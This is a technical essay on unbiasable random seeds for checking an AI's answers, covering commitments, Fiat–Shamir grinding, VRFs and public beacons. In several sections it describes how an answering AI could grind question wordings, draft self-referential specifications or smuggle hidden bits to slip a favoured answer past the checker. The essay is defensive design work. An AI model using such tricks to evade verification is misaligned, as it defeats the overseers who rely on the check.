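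More rounds of messages reduce the advantage without removing it. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that in any two-party protocol of r rounds where honest parties always agree on the result, one party can cheat to shift the probability of heads in the other's result away from 1/2 by at least 1/(8r + 2). Keeping the shift below 1% therefore requires at least 13 rounds, and keeping it below one millionth requires about 125,000.

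The proof considers what each participant would output if the other quit at each point in the protocol. These two default bits are independent before any messages are sent, and they always agree after the last round. The agreement has to build up over the messages in between, so at some point one participant's default must become noticeably more likely to match the other's. A cheat follows the protocol honestly up to that point, looks at its own default bit, and quits either just before or just after sending the next message, depending on the bit. Cleve lists 4r + 1 such strategies and shows that their average effect reaches the bound, so at least one of them does. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the cheat only has to run the honest program and stop early.

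Cleve also gives a protocol that flips r coins in turn and takes the majority. A party who quits can affect at most one coin, which changes the majority with a probability of order 1/√r. According to Choi, later protocols match the lower bound of order 1/r.

For a hash constraint, the problem is milder than the theorem suggests. Suppose that after a refusal, an independent outsider publishes a fresh random string that everyone uses as the seed. Refusing then gives the checker one more draw, which raises a one-in-a-million chance to at most two in a million, and an even chance to 3/4. The last-revealer attack therefore mainly helps a checker that wants a common outcome. A rule that allows unlimited redraws would be much worse.

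### Commitments that open by themselves

In *Timed Commitments*, Boneh and Naor designed a commitment that others can force open if the committer refuses. The committer hides the value behind the result of squaring a number g repeatedly, 2^k times, modulo N. The committer knows the factors of N, which provide a shortcut to the result. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and a thousand computers are hardly faster than one because each squaring needs the result of the last. At a million squarings a second, k = 30 takes about 18 minutes and k = 40 about 13 days. The committer can also prove at the outset that the forced opening will produce the committed value, using a number of steps that grows with k rather than 2^k.

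With a timed commitment, a checker gains nothing by refusing to reveal its contribution, because everyone else gets the seed anyway after a delay. The checker still learns the seed first, as Choi warns about all protocols of this kind, but this does little harm when the question is already final. Choi describes timed commitments as a way around Cleve's bound and proposes a protocol called Bicorn, in which a single slow computation recovers the contributions of everyone who refuses. An older protocol, Unicorn, has no commitments. Everyone publishes a contribution openly, and a deliberately slow function turns the contributions into the seed, so nobody can see the effect of a contribution before the deadline for sending it.

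A timed commitment is only a partial remedy because it cannot hide its value unconditionally. It is designed to let anyone recover the value with enough work, and an answerer that factors N needs hardly any. The checker also has to set k so that the slowest honest participant can recover the value in reasonable time, but the fastest possible answerer can't recover it before b arrives and the question is final. A checker who fears a very capable answerer may prefer an unconditionally hiding commitment and a strict rule about refusals.

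### The signer and the warden

Cryptographers faced these problems in the 1980s, when they tried to stop people from hiding messages in digital signatures. Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who may exchange signed messages only if a warden can read them. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) gives a practical example from arms control, in which a country lets a foreign observation post on its territory send authenticated reports but wants to be sure that they contain no hidden messages.

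Many signature schemes need a fresh random number k for every signature. In the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), one part of the signature, r, is computed from k alone by the formula r = (g^k mod p) mod q, where g, p and q are public. A signer can send a hidden bit by trying values of k until r is even or odd as required. In *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier (1996) describes a dishonest manufacturer who builds a signing chip that tries values of k until r passes 14 secret tests. This takes 16,384 tries on average, or less than two seconds at 10,000 tries a second. Each signature then reveals a 10-bit block of the owner's 160-bit private key, along with 4 bits that identify the block. The chip picks the block at random, so it takes about 54 signatures on average to reveal the whole key. An owner who suspected this couldn't prove it without knowing the secret tests.

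The warden can't simply choose k for the signer, because anyone who knows k can work out the private key and forge signatures. Simmons therefore had them form k together, in steps that Teşeleanu (2021) sets out in *Communicating Through Subliminal-Free Signatures*:

1. The signer picks k' and sends t = g^k' mod p.
2. The warden picks k'' and sends it to the signer.
3. The signer computes k = k'k'' mod (p − 1), signs the message with it, and sends the message and the signature to the warden.
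4. The warden checks that r equals (t^k'' mod p) mod q, and stops the message if it doesn't.

The value t commits the signer to k', and the warden can't compute k' from t without solving the discrete logarithm problem. The signer can no longer steer r by trying values of k.

However, the warden can now plant a message in the signature. Since r depends only on t and k'', the warden can compute r for as many values of k'' as it likes before sending one. Planting ten bits takes about a thousand tries. Simmons called this the cuckoo's channel, because the warden leaves its own message in the signer's signature as a cuckoo leaves its egg in another bird's nest. Teşeleanu notes that r keeps its normal distribution, so the signer sees nothing unusual.

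Blum's coin flip avoids this because Bob has to send b before he can compute anything about the result. Simmons's t hides k' but lets the warden test the outcome. A draw for an AI's answer would have the same flaw if the checker sealed a short seed without padding, because the contributor could find a by trial and then choose b to get the result it wants. Schneier mentions a three-pass protocol that closes the cuckoo's channel. In Desmedt's signature scheme, the signer encrypts its random contribution and opens it only after the warden has chosen, so the warden can't preview the result.

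The signer can also signal through what Teşeleanu calls Desmedt's fail-stop channel. After receiving k'', the signer computes r and sends the signature only if r's parity matches the bit it wants to send. Otherwise it aborts. This is the last-revealer attack, with the signer in the place of a checker that won't open its commitment. Half the attempts fail on average, so the signer can send only a few bits before the warden becomes suspicious. Desmedt doesn't count such a bit as truly hidden because the warden can see the abort and punish it. An answerer can similarly withhold its answer after seeing the seed.

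Even an honest warden can't prove to a third party that a signature is free of hidden bits. Schneier points out that others have to trust the warden's word, because a transcript of the protocol isn't evidence. A warden can make up the transcript afterwards by recovering g^k mod p from the finished signature, which anyone can do, then picking any k'' and calculating the t that fits. The check in the last step succeeds even if the signer chose k alone and filled r with hidden bits.

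Records of a joint draw have this defect too. A checker and a contributor who cooperate can start from any seed, pick *a* at random, set *b* to *a* XOR the seed, and write a commitment to *a*. The record would look like that of an honest draw. They can't easily produce evidence afterwards of the order of events, such as a commitment that a newspaper printed before the question appeared. The prisoners' warden works in private and has no such evidence, but a checker can publish each step as it happens.

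### Who should supply the other half

Having the answerer supply b makes a failed commitment more harmful than it would be with a lone commitment. The answerer might seem a natural second contributor, because it is already part of the exchange and the checker already treats it as an adversary. If the commitment holds, no choice of b helps it. If the commitment fails and the answerer reads a early, it can use b to set the seed to any value after the question is final, and so write odd-or-even rules that fit the answer it has chosen. With a lone commitment, an answerer that reads the value early still has to influence the question to benefit.

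The answerer's contribution, b, can also carry a message. For thirty rules on a million-bit answer, b would be about thirty million random-looking bits, and outsiders need all of them to verify the seed. The constraint in the running example leaves the answerer ten bits of choice, so publishing b could let it send about three million times as much. Desmedt saw the same danger in the random questions a receiver sends to a signer, and had the warden mix its own random bits into them.

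The answerer's participation does little for outsiders. If the developer is the checker, it controls both sides of the draw. When the model runs with fixed settings, the developer can compute its output in advance, so it could predict b and search for a value of a that gives the seed it wants before committing.

An outsider is the better choice, ideally one with a reason to distrust the checker, such as a critic or competitor of the developer. If the outsider secretly works with the checker, the checker is as free to choose the seed as if it had drawn alone. An outsider who secretly works with the answerer can tell it b in advance, but b reveals nothing about the seed while a stays hidden. Rolling dice in public, as at Felten's checkpoint, avoids the question of whose side the outsider is on, but it is slow. A hundred dice give about 258 bits, enough for a short seed that a hash function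 expands into the rules. Thirty million bits would take more than eleven million dice. A public randomness beacon could replace the dice.

A checker that can't find one outsider everyone trusts can ask several and combine their strings with XOR. One honest contributor is then enough to make the seed random, provided all the outsiders commit to their strings before any of them reveals theirs. Otherwise, if the checker has an accomplice who knows a and sends last, that accomplice can cancel out everyone else's contribution.

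Each additional contributor is also another party that can refuse to open its commitment. Choi describes two defences. The first is a deposit that contributors lose if they stay silent, but this also punishes those who fail to respond by accident, and an attacker may try to block a rival's message. The second is for each contributor to split its string into shares in advance, so that a majority of the others can rebuild it. Cleve's bound doesn't rule this out as long as fewer than half of the contributors cheat. Choi warns that this assumption has failed in practice, citing the theft of $625 million from the Ronin network in 2022. With three auditors, any two of whom can rebuild the third's string, a single refusal achieves nothing, but two who collude with the checker can learn every contribution early and decide whether the draw goes ahead.

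## Computing the seed from the question itself

A checker also doesn't need a second contributor if it computes the seed from the question. It hashes the question's final text with a standard cryptographic hash function and expands the result into the odd-or-even rules. Nobody has to roll dice or wait for anyone else, and the checker has no sealed value that it could refuse to open. Anyone with the question can recompute the seed, and the checker can't change the seed without changing the question.

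The hashed text has to include m and everything that determines S, because the checker could see the seed and then change anything the text leaves out.

### Twenty synonyms

Under this method, the checker can't choose the seed directly but can still influence it by changing the question's wording. The checker can write "companies" or "firms", "must" or "has to", "AI models" or "AI systems". Twenty such choices give 2^20, or about a million, wordings with the same meaning but different seeds. One of the graphics cards from the BADA55 search could hash them all in under a hundredth of a second.

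In the licensing example, a random seed had about a 0.00037 chance of eliminating every recommendation except the developer's favourite. About 390 of the million wordings would do this, and with only thirteen words that could each be swapped for a synonym, the developer would still have a 95% chance of finding one. The wording would give a critic no evidence of manipulation, because "firms" is as natural a word as "companies".

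Putting the question into a fixed standard form can remove differences in spacing, line breaks and capital letters, but no simple rule removes differences between synonyms. The number of plausible wordings limits grinding, whereas a freely chosen seed has no such limit. But a ten-page specification contains hundreds of small wording choices, so the limit is far too high to matter.

An answerer that drafts or edits the question gains the same power, because any edit changes the seed. It could compute the seed for every combination of twenty small corrections and propose only the combination with the most favourable seed. The checker might accept every correction as an improvement. When the seed is public before the question is written, replacing "find" with "produce" gains the answerer nothing, because the favoured answers stay the same.

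### A text that already exists

Grinding is impossible if the text was final before anyone had a reason to steer it. A checker who wants a proof of a famous conjecture can compute the seed by hashing the statement as it appears in a dated release of Lean's standard library. An answerer may have had access to the seed since its training, but it can't reword a statement that is already published.

The checker still has to choose a release, a hash function and a way to turn the result into rules. Bernstein and colleagues found 880,000 plausible ways to derive a curve from a natural constant, so the checker should publish its procedure before choosing the question.

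A frozen question also gives everyone time to prepare, which matters if answers can refer to things that don't exist yet. Suppose the question asks for a program that may call any published software package. The answerer, or a supplier working with it, can write a favoured program that calls a new package and choose the package's name so that the program meets the rules. With thirty rules, about one name in a billion works, and there are more than five trillion nine-letter names. Proofs within one release of a library don't have this problem, because they can use only what the release contains.

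If a question is written for the occasion, the checker can limit the choice of wording with a template, such as "Prove or refute statement X of release Y". A policy question rarely fits a template, so its seed must also depend on something the writer can't know while writing, such as a later beacon value mixed into the hash.

### Hashing the whole exchange

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir built digital signatures by replacing a verifier's random coins with a hash, and cryptographers have used the technique since. *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes the usual case of a proof with three messages. The prover sends a message α, the verifier replies with random coins β, and the prover sends a final message γ. The Fiat–Shamir transformation sets β = h(x‖α), the hash of the statement x followed by α, so the prover can compute β itself and send the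 whole proof at once.

A dishonest prover can try many first messages until it gets a β that suits it. *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) proves an error bound for its own variant that grows in proportion to t, the number of hash evaluations the prover can make. Proof systems can tolerate this because their challenges can be very long. If a single try succeeds with probability 2^−128, even 2^60 tries succeed with probability only 2^−68. A hash constraint can't have a margin this large, because m can't exceed |S| without eliminating nearly every answer. In the running example, a million tries use up the whole margin.

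If the checker hashes a conversation that includes the answerer's own messages, those messages serve as α. The answerer can rephrase its last message until the hash gives a favorable seed, even if the checker wrote every word of the question.

Leaving the answerer's messages out of the hash can be worse. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, by Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, describes a flaw in proof-checking software for Linea, a blockchain network. An audit found the flaw in September 2023, and the developers released a fix in October. The verifier combined two checks into one using a random number u, which it computed by hashing the exchange without two of the prover's messages. A dishonest prover could therefore compute u first and then solve two linear equations for the omitted messages, and the verifier would have accepted a false statement practically every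 time.

For an AI's answer, the corresponding mistake would be to hash the original question and then let the answerer settle a detail of the specification. The checker can avoid both problems by ending the conversation, writing the final question itself, and hashing only that question. The answerer then influences the seed only through phrases the checker copies from the answerer's messages.

### A statement that computes its own challenge

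The grinding formula assumes that each new wording is like a fresh random draw. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows how that assumption can fail. It describes an attack on proof systems based on the GKR protocol, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a large circuit produces a claimed output. Some blockchain networks rely on such systems.

Arnon and Yogev explain the principle with a toy protocol:

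1. The prover chooses a circuit C and claims to know a secret input w for which C outputs y. It supplies a short fingerprint of C and a commitment to w.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge ρ.
3. The prover reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C outputs y, or if C outputs a 0 followed by ρ.

The odd second condition does little harm while ρ is random, because the prover has fixed C and w before seeing ρ. Under Fiat–Shamir, ρ is a hash of the earlier messages, and the prover can build a circuit that computes this hash and outputs a 0 followed by the hash. If y begins with a 1, the circuit never outputs y, so the claim is false, but the verifier accepts it. The prover doesn't have to try many circuits, and a better hash function wouldn't prevent the attack, because the circuit can compute whichever function the verifier uses.

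Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only circuits too simple to compute the hash, or using a hash too complex for the circuits. Arnon and Yogev call this "highly impractical", since hash functions are designed to be simple and proof systems are built to handle large circuits. They instead have the prover solve a slow puzzle before getting the challenge. The prover hashes its first message to get the puzzle, solves it, and hashes the message together with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle takes more steps than the circuit has, so the circuit can't compute its own challenge. The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. Arnon and Yogev prove this secure only for three-message protocols in an idealised model, and they warn that an attacker might exploit weaknesses in a real hash function that the model leaves out.

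Opinions differ on how much the attack matters. Arnon and Yogev find it "particularly alarming" because it applies to systems in use. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds it exciting as theory but expects no practical break, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. More general results also rely on artificial examples. Chen and colleagues recall that Goldwasser and Kalai constructed three protocols such that any real hash function makes at least one of them insecure. Chen and colleagues extend the negative results to cheats who can run only very shallow circuits.

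Schneier's point is less reassuring when the answerer helps to write the question, because it can contrive the situation itself. Suppose it drafts a specification that requires every program to begin with a 40-bit "checksum". The specification includes a function that hashes the specification, derives the thirty odd-or-even rules, and solves them for the checksum that makes the answerer's favourite program pass. A solution almost always exists, as it did for the 40-bit identifier. Every other program must carry the same checksum, and its chance of passing is still only one in a billion. The answerer needs only one wording to get its favourite through, so a checker who counted the possible wordings would be falsely reassured.

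The safest response is to keep the answerer from writing any part of the specification or test program. A slow hash is a weaker defence. If computing a seed takes an hour and the test program may run for only a minute, the program can't compute the seed of its own specification. Grinding through a million wordings would also take one machine more than a century, but a thousand machines would finish in about six weeks.

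### A hash with a secret key

A verifiable random function (VRF) prevents the answerer from computing seeds for draft questions. It is a hash function with a secret key. *RFC 9381*, by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, gives detailed specifications. The key holder first publishes a public key. Once the question is final, the key holder uses the secret key to compute the seed from the question's text, along with a proof that the seed is correct. Anyone with the public key can check the proof.

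In the version based on RSA, the proof is a digital signature on the text, made without any random input, and the seed is a hash of that signature. Each text has only one valid signature, so the key holder can't offer a second seed for the same question.

An answerer that doesn't know the key can suggest any number of edits without learning which seed each would produce. This protection fails if the answerer can break the key, or if the key holder will compute seeds for drafts on request, since every draft is then another try. The key holder should therefore compute a seed for only one text per question.

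The key holder can compute the seed for any text at any time. If the checker holds the key, it can try different wordings of the question until one gives a seed it likes, just as it could with an ordinary hash. Publishing a key in effect commits its holder to one seed for each possible question, but it has the same weakness as any commitment made by one party alone. A developer who already knows the question can privately generate keys until one gives a seed it likes, and publish only that key.

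The choice of key can also bias the seeds for questions that nobody has written yet. In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues point out that the original definition of a VRF guarantees nothing about the outputs if the key holder chooses the key dishonestly. In one family of designs, the key contains a random number for each bit of the input, and the function multiplies together the numbers for the bits that are 1. A dishonest key holder can use α, α², α³ and so on instead, so that the output depends only on the sum of the positions of the 1s. With 256-bit inputs, only 32,897 outputs are then possible, and the most likely one comes up about once in 3,000 random inputs. The key holder can therefore guess the seed for an unknown question about that often, whereas a correct guess would be practically impossible with an honest key.

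Carnemolla and colleagues found that essentially every known design whose proof doesn't treat a hash function as perfectly random can be biased in some way. Hashing the output fixes this if the hash behaves like a random function, and the designs in RFC 9381 include this step. But Goldberg and colleagues warn against using the RSA version when the key holder might cheat in generating the key, because the key holder may then be able to prove two different seeds for the same text. Their elliptic-curve version, with a check on the public key, avoids this problem. Even with that version, a malicious key holder's seed is unpredictable only if the key holder can't predict the question.

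An independent key holder is therefore better than the checker, as long as it doesn't collude with whoever writes the question. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) makes the reliance on this condition its main criticism of VRFs. Once the public key is published, every input has a fixed output, so a colluding key holder can predict the seed for each wording and help the question writer pick the wording with the best seed. Even an honest key holder can't prevent grinding if it answers every request, because the writer can submit many inputs and use the one with the most favourable output.

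### A fresh sample from a quantum computer

Yeoh and colleagues at JPMorganChase propose replacing the fixed function with a source that gives a new result each time. A client, who would be the checker here, hashes the latest block of a blockchain together with the input and a label for the occasion. The hash determines a set of random quantum circuits. A provider runs them on a quantum computer and posts the measured strings to the blockchain before a deadline.

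A verifier then has to establish that the strings came from a quantum computer. Each circuit produces some strings much more often than others, and finding out which ones takes a conventional computer a long time. If a circuit has N possible outputs, the test score is

score = N · (average probability of the returned strings) − 1.

Ideal quantum samples score about 1, and strings chosen without knowledge of the likely outputs score about 0. A high score for strings posted before the deadline is evidence that many of them were fresh and random. The verifier then combines the strings with a second seed, which the provider must not know when it posts them, and extracts nearly uniform bits. The provider can't calculate the final result in advance, so it gains nothing by running the circuits repeatedly and posting the strings it prefers.

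The security proof needs several assumptions:

- Nobody can fake a high score more cheaply than by simulating the circuits.
- The provider has enough conventional computing power to fake only some of the strings, and takes the rest honestly from the quantum computer.
- Blocks appear on time, their hashes are hard to predict, and the miners who produce them are honest.
- The second seed stays secret until the provider has responded. It can come from an honest verifier or, if nobody trusts the verifier, from the hash of the block that records the response.

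The first assumption might fail for a very capable answerer, which might know a faster way to simulate the circuits. Making the circuits harder isn't a simple solution, because the verifier has to calculate the same probabilities to compute the score. Yeoh and colleagues estimate that this calculation could take less than one GPU-hour if the provider uses enough quantum computers in parallel to answer quickly.

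Fresh outputs would also let a client run the protocol repeatedly and keep the best result, whereas a VRF gives the same seed however often someone asks. Yeoh and colleagues therefore have the verifier accept only the first transcript on the blockchain for a given input and label. A checker could still get around that rule by submitting twenty wordings of a question as twenty different inputs. These attempts would at least be public, and outsiders could reject them if the checker had to register one label for each question beforehand.

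If outsiders trust none of the participants, both the circuits and the second seed come from block hashes. A checker who trusts the blockchain enough for this could use a block hash directly. Yeoh and colleagues reply that their protocol can produce many separate samples from one block, and that it stays secure if someone biases the block hash by a few bits. A checker who needs one seed for one question has little use for the extra samples, and may prefer accepting a few bits of bias to paying for a quantum computer.

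## Taking the seed from a public beacon

A block hash can serve as a seed because it appears on a schedule, everyone can read it, and nobody picked it to suit the question. A randomness beacon is a public service built to supply such values. At set times it emits a pulse, which is a fresh random value with a digital signature. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022) credits the idea to Michael Rabin, who formalised it in 1983. *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (Bonneau, 2025) describes an ideal beacon as one that gives the whole public the same uniformly random number in every period, and that no attacker can predict, manipulate or block. Every real beacon falls short of this in some way, so a checker who uses one has to trust somebody.

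### Register first, then wait

Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues (2019), in *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, set out a procedure for draws that outsiders can check later. Their example is an election office that picks polling places for an audit. For an AI's answer, the steps are:

1. The checker writes a record that contains the question, the test program, m, the family of hash functions and the program that turns a seed into rules. The record also names one future pulse of one beacon, and says what happens if that pulse never appears.
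2. The checker publishes H, the hash of the record.
3. Everyone waits for the pulse.
4. The checker computes the seed as hash(H ‖ pulse), and the program expands it into the odd-or-even rules.
5. The checker gives the question and the rules to the answerer, and publishes the record so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

Nobody knows the seed while the question can still change, so the bound |D|/m holds without any extra factor. The twenty synonyms that broke a seed computed from the question alone are harmless here, because nobody can yet compute the seed for any wording. The answerer may even help draft the question. Hashing H together with the pulse also gives different seeds to questions that share a pulse.

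The record has to name the pulse. If it named only the beacon, the checker could wait for a pulse it liked. In the licensing example, about one seed in 2,700 eliminated every recommendation except the developer's favourite. A beacon with one pulse a minute produces such a seed about every 45 hours on average, and one with a pulse every three seconds does so in a little over two hours. Kelsey and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who can't publish a record beforehand use the pulse at noon Universal Time by default, preferably on the first of the month. Anyone who uses a different pulse should explain why.

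The checker must also register H before the named pulse exists. Otherwise, it can compute the seed for every wording and register the best one, just as if there were no beacon. Registering several records for the same question would have the same effect, so outsiders need a register that accepts only one record per question, as with commitments.

Even honest corrections must end once the program is registered. Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit* points out that someone who notices an error early can keep quiet, look at the result, and report the error only if the result is unwelcome. A checker could likewise leave a small bug in the test program as an excuse for a second draw.

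### One operator: the NIST beacon

NIST, the US standards agency, started its beacon project in 2011, put a prototype online in 2013 and upgraded it in 2018. Every minute, the beacon publishes a "pulse" containing 512 random bits, a timestamp, a signature and the hash of the previous pulse. Changing an old pulse would change the hashes in every later one, so anyone who had saved a later pulse could notice the change. NIST's project page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, last updated in February 2025, describes the beacon as available online. On the beacon's own page, NIST labels the current version a beta and a work in progress.

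The signature shows that NIST issued the pulse, but not that nobody knew the value beforehand. Kelsey and colleagues describe how a compromised beacon program could generate its supposedly random bits by encrypting a counter with a secret key. The bits would look random to anyone without the key, but an accomplice who had it could predict them indefinitely.

The value that users take from a pulse is a hash that covers the signature, so the program can't set it directly. But it could grind, which means trying different inputs until one produces a favorable hash. If its hardware makes 2^20 signatures a minute, it gains 20 bits of steering, which uses up the one-in-a-million margin of the running example. If it produces a day's pulses in advance, it can then spend a full day on one pulse and gain about ten more bits. At m = 2^30, a program with access to the registered record would then have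 about a 63% chance of getting one particular answer past the constraint.

Kelsey and colleagues' defence is to occasionally add an outside value, such as another beacon's output, to the pulses. Nobody can compute the later pulses before that value exists. A checker should therefore name a pulse soon after a scheduled insertion, which leaves a dishonest program little time to grind.

Raikwar and Gligoroski report that centralised beacons lost much of the public's trust after the discovery of a backdoor in Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Bonneau writes that such beacons offer "no verifiability whatsoever". Insiders have also abused random draws. Verdict cites, for example, the Hot Lotto fraud, committed by Eddie Tipton, the lottery organisation's director of information security.

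### Many operators: drand

The drand beacon, launched in 2019, divides the operator's power among many organisations. The League of Entropy, which runs it, includes Cloudflare, the Ethereum Foundation, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. Each node holds a share of one secret signing key. In every round the nodes produce partial signatures, and any 11 of them (out of 20 in March 2025, according to Bonneau) are enough to make the full signature, which determines the pulse. Each round has only one valid signature, so the nodes cannot generate several and choose the one that gives the pulse they prefer.

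On August 23, 2023, the League started quicknet, a drand network with a pulse every three seconds. As drand (2023) explained, quicknet is "unchained", so anyone can tell in advance what message the nodes will sign in a future round. The signature stays unknown until the nodes make it. This design also allows timelock encryption, in which someone encrypts a message that everyone can read once a chosen round arrives.

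Eleven dishonest nodes could pool their shares and compute every future pulse. They couldn't change the values, but they could tell a checker which wording of a question, or which round, had the best seed. Outsiders would see no sign of this because the pulses would look normal. Ten nodes could stop the beacon by refusing to sign, which everyone would see at once.

A drand network can also shut down before the named round. In July 2023, drand (2023) announced that it would shut down fastnet, quicknet's predecessor, that December. In the meantime it cut the nodes from 21 to 14 and the number needed to sign from 11 to 8. A record that named a fastnet round due that October would have relied on fewer organisations than its author expected, and a round due in 2024 would never have been published.

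More recently, League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* showed every system working on February 28, 2026, with no downtime in the previous 90 days. The League has a maintenance plan through the last quarter of 2026. The cryptocurrency network Filecoin uses drand to decide who creates each block, so its members have a reason to keep the beacon running.

### CURBy: a physics experiment with an audit trail

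The Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy) tries to prove that its bits were unpredictable. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in June 2025) describes how it does this, using what physicists call a Bell test. A laser creates pairs of entangled photons, and two stations about 110 metres apart each measure one photon of every pair. Each station picks its measurement setting at random, too late for even a signal at the speed of light to carry the choice to the other station before that station records its result. The two sets of results still match more often than any plan made in advance would allow, so they can't have existed beforehand.

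To produce one pulse, three parties take turns:

1. The University of Colorado publishes the parameters of the statistical analysis.
2. NIST runs 15 million trials in about a minute, passes the data to the university and publishes a hash of them.
3. The university checks that the data contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability, and commits to using the next drand pulse.
4. When that pulse arrives, the university uses it as the seed of an extractor, which condenses the data to 512 nearly uniform bits.

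In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts (99.7%) succeeded, and each success gave 512 bits. Most of the failures came from software errors in the devices that record the photons. The error in uniformity, multiplied by the probability of success, is at most 2^−64.

Each party records its steps on its own hash chain, where every block contains the hash of the block before it. In the Twine protocol, blocks also contain hashes of blocks on other parties' chains. If NIST replaced Monday's data on Tuesday, the hash of Monday's block would change. The university's chain would still hold the old hash, so anyone who compared the two would see the mismatch. To hide the change, NIST would have to rewrite its own later blocks and those of every party whose chain refers to them, which gets harder as more parties join.

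The chains expose later changes, but they can't show that NIST's original data came from real photons. Kavuri and colleagues assume that the recording devices work faithfully, and NIST's project page says that a Bell test gives assurance to the people who operate it, not to outside observers. Invented data would still be of limited use for steering the output, because NIST publishes the hash before drand's pulse exists and so gets only one try, unless it can also predict drand. Grinding the output would take a dishonest laboratory and 11 dishonest drand nodes working together.

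CURBy's schedule is awkward for a checker. In those 40 days it produced about 186 pulses a day, usually three and a half to five and a half minutes after each request. The detectors need extreme cold, and the experiment stops for about seven hours a day while the cooling equipment recovers. A record would therefore have to identify a pulse by something like "the first pulse requested after noon" instead of by the minute. In June 2025, NIST described CURBy as a free public service that broadcasts daily. The university also runs an ordinary beacon, which emits 512 bits every minute.

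### Values from blockchains

A blockchain produces unpredictable values without anyone having to set up a beacon. The record can name a future Bitcoin block by its number and use that block's hash as the seed. Miners compete to find each block, and finding one takes so much computation that nobody can try millions of valid blocks in private. But a miner who finds a block with an unwelcome hash can discard it and let another miner find a replacement.

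In *Bitcoin Beacon*, Bentov, Gabizon and Zuckerman (2016) show that a miner with a fraction p of the computing power, who can afford to lose rewards indefinitely, can bias any bit extracted from the chain by at least p/12, regardless of how many blocks the extraction uses or how it combines them. If the bit comes from one block, a single chance to discard a block gives a bias of p/4. A miner with a quarter of the power could therefore raise the probability of the outcome they want from 50% to about 56%.

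Bentov and colleagues can make the bias from a miner with a limited budget as small as they like by combining many blocks. But the number of blocks needed for a bias of ε grows like (1/ε²)·log²(1/ε). At ten minutes a block, producing a single bit with a bias of 1% takes years, even if the constant factor is only one.

The bias matters less for a hash constraint with a large m. Suppose an honest draw gives the miner's preferred result with a small probability x, and the miner discards any block it finds that gives a different result, until a competitor publishes a block. The probability then rises to about x/(1 − p). A miner with a quarter of the computing power (p = 0.25) raises a one-in-a-million chance to 1.33 in a million, whereas a corrupt beacon program could make the result nearly certain.

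Ethereum has its own random value, RANDAO. Ethereum assigns one validator to propose a block in each twelve-second slot. The block includes a value that only the proposer's secret key can produce, and the network XORs that value into RANDAO. Proposers can't choose their values, but they can skip their turn, which leaves RANDAO unchanged. The last proposer before the named block knows both possible results and can pick one. An attacker that holds the last k slots can choose among 2^k results.

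If the attacker holds a share s of all validators, it controls exactly the last k slots with probability (1 − s)s^k. If s is below one half, it can choose among (1 − s)/(1 − 2s) results on average. At s = 20%, that average is 1.33, so the attacker can make a rare result about a third more likely and raise an even chance to about 56%. At s = 33%, it can make a rare result about twice as likely. These figures exclude attacks that span several rounds of assignments.

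A proposer who skips a turn loses its block reward, but Bonneau cites a 2024 paper in which Alpturer and Weinberg found that skipping was still profitable for validators who want to win more turns as proposer. Someone who wants a particular AI answer may value the result far more than a block reward. Ethereum also announces its proposers several minutes ahead, so a checker with friends among the validators could name a block that comes right after those validators' turns. The record should name a block far enough ahead that nobody knows the proposers yet.

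| Source | Operator | Interval | What users have to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | One US agency | 1 minute | The agency and its equipment | An insider can predict pulses or grind them |
| drand quicknet | League of Entropy | 3 seconds | That fewer than 11 of 20 nodes collude | Eleven nodes can predict every pulse, unseen |
| CURBy | NIST and the University of Colorado, with drand | Irregular, usually 3.5 to 5.5 minutes after a request | The recording devices, or else drand | Daily pauses; no fixed times |
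| Bitcoin block hash | Competing miners | About 10 minutes | That no miner has a large share and a strong motive | Miners can discard blocks |
| Ethereum RANDAO | Validators in turn | 12 seconds | That the last proposers before the named block have no stake in the result | Proposers can skip their turns |

### Early knowledge, outages and accomplices

Even an honest operator sees a pulse slightly before everyone else. Kelsey and colleagues report that the NIST design unavoidably gives the beacon program its next random value at least a full interval before release. This is harmless if the question was already final when the program got the value. A longer head start is more dangerous. An attacker who controls the beacon's clock can make the program produce a day's pulses within an hour, and a corrupt database can leak them early while still releasing them to the public on schedule. A checker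 who received the leaked pulses could try different wordings of the question and register the one that gave the best draw. Registration should therefore come well before the pulse, with a scheduled outside value between the two.

A beacon can also be offline when a seed is needed. Algorand Foundation's *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident* reports that a configuration change took its blockchain beacon offline for about 23 minutes. After a restart, the beacon published the overdue values within 11 minutes. It could still produce them because it computes its values with a secret key, but during the gap the key holder could have known them before the public did. A power failure at NIST's beacon would instead leave a permanent gap, because the program skips the pulses it misses.

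Even a perfect beacon gives its pulse to everyone at once, so NIST warns users not to take secret keys from it. If the record is public, the answerer's accomplices learn the seed when the answerer does. They can search for a favoured answer that survives and post it where an answerer with internet access will find it. The bound |D|/m covers this, since it limits the chance that such an answer exists. But it doesn't cover accomplices who create new favoured answers after the pulse, for instance by publishing a software package with a carefully chosen name. The record should therefore restrict answers to material that existed before the pulse.

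The checker can guard against both the operator and the accomplices by adding a private value *a*. It puts a commitment to *a* in the record, and the seed becomes hash(H ‖ pulse ‖ *a*). The beacon's operator can no longer test pulses, because it doesn't know *a*. The checker can't choose a useful *a* either, since it doesn't know the pulse when it commits, so the two could control the seed only by working together.

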